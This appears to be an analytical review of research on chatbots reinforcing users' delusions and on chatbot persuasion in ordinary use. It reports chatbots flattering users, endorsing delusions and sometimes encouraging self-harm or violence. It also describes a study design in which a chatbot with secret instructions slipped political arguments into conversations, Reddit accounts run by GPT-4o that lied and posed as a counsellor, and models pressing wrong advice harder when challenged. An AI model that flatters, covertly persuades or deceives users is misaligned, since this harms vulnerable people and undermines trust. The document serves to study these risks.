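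Chatbots handled crises inconsistently. The researchers checked every message flagged as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. The 17% may be an error, since it matches the rate for discouraging violence.

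Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI had withdrawn. Another 12% were with GPT-5, which also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but the sample was too small to compare the two models. The researchers stopped collecting logs in January 2026, so the logs don't cover models released later.

### Who influenced whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* looks for influence in both directions between users and chatbots. It appears to use the same 19 people's logs, so it is not independent confirmation. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. The higher rate alone does not show who influenced whom, because a chatbot might elaborate at length on whatever the user already believed.

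The researchers therefore built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, it has the form:

log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + influence of earlier chatbot messages + influence of user's own earlier messages

The equation for a chatbot's message has the same form. Each delusional message adds to the influence on later ones, and that influence fades at a steady rate. If new delusional messages arrive before it has faded, the effects build up.

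| Influence | Strength when new (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect, but only about 5% of it remained two turns later. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, because it kept building on what it had already written. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it.

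If that is right, training a chatbot not to agree with a strange new idea would solve only part of the problem, because the chatbot would also need to recover after agreeing once. Developers could test this without putting anyone at risk by replaying a real conversation up to some point, with and without the chatbot's earlier endorsements, and comparing its next replies.

The model predicted users' messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on them. This counts against the idea that chatbots only echoed their users, but it does not prove that the chatbots influenced them. A user who has read a book about machine consciousness may talk about it for an hour, and both sides will produce delusional messages while the subject lasts. The chatbot's messages would then help predict the user's next ones even if they had no effect on the user.

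Coding errors could create the same impression. According to human raters, about a third of the user messages that the language model labelled delusional were not delusional, and it missed a fifth of the user messages that were. If it misses a user's delusional remark but catches the chatbot's reply, and the user then returns to the delusion, the chatbot will seem to have introduced it. The language model also read the preceding messages before labelling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could lead it to label the user's ambiguous answer delusional. The statistical model treats every label as correct, so its narrow intervals don't include the uncertainty from these errors.

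### What "AI psychosis" means

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a November 2023 editorial that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The label "AI psychosis" spread in mid-2025, when news outlets began reporting such cases. That August, after users, relatives and journalists had written to him, Østergaard called for systematic research.

AI psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader state that can also include hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Several psychiatrists object that the reported cases mostly feature delusions without the other signs, so "psychosis" is usually the wrong word. Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions" for this reason. Someone with a new and alarming belief needs a proper assessment,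 and a label that assumes the cause could lead a doctor to overlook mania, drug use or an illness that began earlier.

Unlike most news stories, clinical reports describe people whom doctors have examined. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco published a case in 2025 of a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the same university, reported treating 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms linked to long chatbot use, most of them young adults with existing vulnerabilities. Moore and colleagues also describe a review of a large set of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

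Some of these patients might have become delusional anyway. In 1919 a psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Technology can supply the content of a delusion without causing it. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can agree with a frightened user that they are in danger and suggest who might be responsible. That makes it more plausible that a chatbot could worsen a delusion, as Dohnány and colleagues propose. But case reports cannot show how the same patient would have fared without the chatbot.

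### How common it is

Logs from 19 people who all had delusions cannot show how often chatbot users develop them. Clinical reports have a similar limitation, because clinicians see people who became ill and not the many who used the same chatbot without trouble. More than 60% of the Human Line Project's members had no history of mental illness, but people who know they have an illness may be less likely to blame a chatbot or join such a group. The figure therefore does not mean that healthy users face most of the risk.

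The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of a mental health emergency in a given week, or 70,000 of every 100 million users. This is not an estimate of delusions caused by chatbots, because some people in any large population are in crisis each week, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they already use.

Rare events are also hard to count automatically. Suppose 50 in 100,000 users are in crisis and a detector finds all of them, but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It will report about 100 cases, half of them false. When Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages that their language model had flagged as violent, they confirmed only 82. They recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

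A better estimate would start with a random sample of users, including those with no complaints. Researchers would need permission to read their conversations, and clinicians would have to interview some of the users, because a transcript alone may not be enough to tell a delusion from role-play, religious belief or a joke.

### Whether the chatbot caused, worsened or recorded the belief

*The Dynamics of Delusion* describes an experiment on chatbots and delusions as unethical. Deliberately giving people a chatbot that encourages delusions certainly would be, but testing a safer chatbot is different. A company that had developed a less sycophantic version could release it to a random half of its users, then follow both groups for several months before giving it to everyone.

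Possible results would point to different explanations:

- If the chatbot only records delusions that people would have had anyway, the two groups should have equally many new cases and equally severe ones.
- If it worsens existing delusions, people who already had unusual beliefs should fare better with the safer version, while new cases should be about as common in both groups.
- If it causes delusions, fewer people with no earlier signs should develop them with the safer version.

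The researchers would have to measure these outcomes outside the conversation, for example through interviews or hospital records that participants had agreed to share. If a chatbot starts to question a man's theory, he may stop mentioning it to the chatbot but still believe it as firmly as before, and his chat log would look like a recovery.

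## How much persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

The people in those chat logs chose to return to the same subject. A company or campaign that wanted to change political opinions would mostly have to reach people who had opened a chatbot for something else, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes both steps into account when comparing the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. In most experiments, researchers pay people to have the conversation, which ensures that they receive the message, so the results measure only how far they accept it. If a conversation changes the votes of 10 in 100 people who have it, but only 3 in 100 people would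 ever have it, a campaign gains 0.3 votes per 100 people.

Chen and colleagues, cited by Simon, estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest even though chatbots cost very little to run, presumably because much of the money goes on getting people's attention.

Experiments could also understate the danger, because participants usually use an unfamiliar chatbot only once. Ordinary users may have relied on the same chatbot for months, and that chatbot could repeat an argument to them many times.

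### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

To test persuasion in more ordinary conditions, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI could bring a file of their preferences. For four weeks, participants got used to the service through paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

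The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The chatbot had secret instructions to look for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes and automation. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. A second model checked the result and deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

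The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. They also paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, but the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

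Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on basic income, the covert persuasion would produce a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The interval for the covert effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so even its upper end is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign of an effect building up.

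### Why rarity is only part of the answer

The average for the covert group includes many people who never received the message. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the extra share of people whom the covert instructions had reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Here 0.51 is the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the others heard no argument and did not change their views, the whole average effect must come from this half. If vaguer mentions of basic income also had an effect, 0.07 is slightly too high.

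If the rarity of arguments were the only reason the average shift was small, the people who received an argument would have moved by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the average for the whole group would have been 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). The actual average was about a fifth of that.

Hearing more arguments did not seem to change people's attitudes more. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but their attitudes shifted no further.

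One likely reason is that the mentions were short. A covert conversation typically had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received any covert argument had nearly three such conversations on average, so they may have read around 150 of these words, about 70% as many as in the open conversation. Yet their views shifted only a fifth as much. A few remarks spread over several weeks are probably less persuasive than a sustained argument in which people can raise objections and get answers.

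Timing may account for another part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while some people in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from others. Politeness may also have inflated the result of the open conversation, since participants could easily tell which position the chatbot was arguing for.

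An earlier test on the same service suggests that covert instructions can shift attitudes when people have a reason to discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either secretly argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was too small to detect.

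| Form of persuasion | When measured | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks on basic income, whole group | End of eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Covert remarks, people who received an argument | End of eight weeks | 0.07 |
| Covert remarks, people who received an argument and had a recent opening | Within 24 hours of an opening | 0.14 |
| Covert argument in a paid discussion of social media | While the instructions were active | 0.17 |
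| Open conversation about basic income | Within minutes | 0.36 |

### What users noticed

People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by 0.13) than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). However, they trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages.

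A company could persuade more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. The researchers also took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and generated a second reply to each using the openly persuasive chatbot's instructions. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs.

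Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for answers that have become more political. This would work less well against a company that targeted only certain users, since an auditor's test account might never receive the altered answers.

### Limits in both directions

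Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Attitudes to basic income are easier to change than attitudes to abortion or a presidential candidate. The researchers also paid people to keep talking and suggested helpful topics.

Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not fine-tune the model for persuasion or feed it biased web pages. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks before the persuasion began. They also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information, and warnings can make people harder to persuade.

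Fewer than one in 1,000 invited voters enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than the average voter. The researchers cancelled a second follow-up because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

The results also depended on which side the chatbot took. The model worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, and it often softened the arguments against by first acknowledging the policy's benefits. The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations when the chatbot argued for the policy and 0.022 when it argued against it. In the open conversation, the effect was larger when the chatbot argued against the policy, so the covert difference was not simply due to supporters being harder to persuade.

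### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when a user raises the subject. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Of the American conversations, about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, or about 25 in every 250,000.

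Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from April and May and a narrower category, "politics and public record". That category made up about half a percent of American conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May but barely changed in states that voted later.

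A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If someone has five conversations a day for 40 days, and each of the 200 has a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance that at least one is about an election is 64% (1 − 0.9949²⁰⁰). A few enthusiasts probably have many of these conversations, which would make the share of people involved lower, but the percentages published so far are not enough to calculate how much lower.

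According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American Claude conversations on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. This timing matters because persuasion that fades within weeks is of little use to a campaign in August but can still affect votes on Election Day.

Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. This is plausible for a presidential race but less so for the election of a county judge, about whom even a keen voter may know nothing. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots changed Americans' views most on a little-known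 ballot measure.

Some voters do ask chatbots for voting recommendations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from advancing. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both women advanced to the general election. A company that wanted to influence this voter would not have needed to bring up politics, because she had already asked for a recommendation.

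### Persuasion without instructions

Chatbots also use persuasive techniques without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using a language model to play users who responded in 15 ways, such as arguing or venting. They instructed the chatbot to persuade in only some of the conversations.

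Another language model labelled the persuasion techniques in the replies. Chatbots that were not instructed to persuade used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, while 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts contained one. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. People were more likely than the chatbots to appeal to negative emotions or describe their own experience. The chatbots used encouragement in 53.1% of their replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% of their replies overall.

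The labels cover much ordinary good advice, so the near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics counts as appealing to logic, and a friend who says things will get better counts as offering encouragement. A long reply is also more likely than a short comment to contain at least one technique. The researchers studied simulated users, so they could not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

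The audit does show that chatbots almost always give reasons for their advice. A model that tends to favour one kind of answer may push many users in the same direction without anyone planning it. Users who question an answer may even get a stronger push. MIT Sloan describes a study of employees at the consulting firm BCG in which questioning a model's suggestions led it to defend them more forcefully, even when they were wrong. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

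### The dispute over real-world effects

Tadepalli argues that if chatbots persuaded people in ordinary life as well as they do in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. He looked for them in the 2026 midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

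This is weak evidence about chatbots, because even an AI-made advertisement is not a conversation. Election results are also too crude a measure to rule out small effects. If AI had added half a point to the Republican vote, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it.

Tadepalli's evidence on text messages is more relevant. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign contacted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. If the chatbot changed the votes of 5% of those who replied, roughly what one chatbot achieved in the Canadian experiment, the campaign would gain 85 votes.

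He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Their main problem was finding an audience, which fits Simon's view that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

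Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments do not hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, since experiments have shifted the views of committed believers in conspiracy theories and strong opponents of a drug law.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI beat professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but gives more weight to AI's apparently limited impact outside the laboratory. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and capturing attention, and on that definition places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional.

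Linch also describes AI that seems to have been more persuasive outside the laboratory. In an OpenAI test, contractors compared GPT-4o's arguments with ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, they ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The accounts also lied, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The two tests used different measures, so the higher ranking may not be due to the setting. People on the forum had also asked strangers to argue with them, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention in the usual way.

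Velez and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could still matter in a close election. Suppose 30% of voters use one company's chatbot, and covert persuasion makes 1% of them switch sides. That is 0.3% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.6 points. The 1% comes from the basic income experiment, where the true effect could easily be zero, and voters would probably be harder to move in a contest between well-known candidates. The opportunity for such persuasion may still grow, since more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election.

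The argument from exposure is weakest for subjects that people regularly bring to a chatbot themselves, such as their health or relationships. Someone who asks whether to start a treatment or leave a partner is likely to read the whole answer. A company that wanted to promote a particular clinic would not have to steer such a user towards medicine. Someone who returns to the same worry every evening may also hear the same advice dozens of times, and each new message they send may reinforce it. The eight-week experiment is weak evidence about these cases, because it tested brief remarks about a policy that most participants had not asked about.
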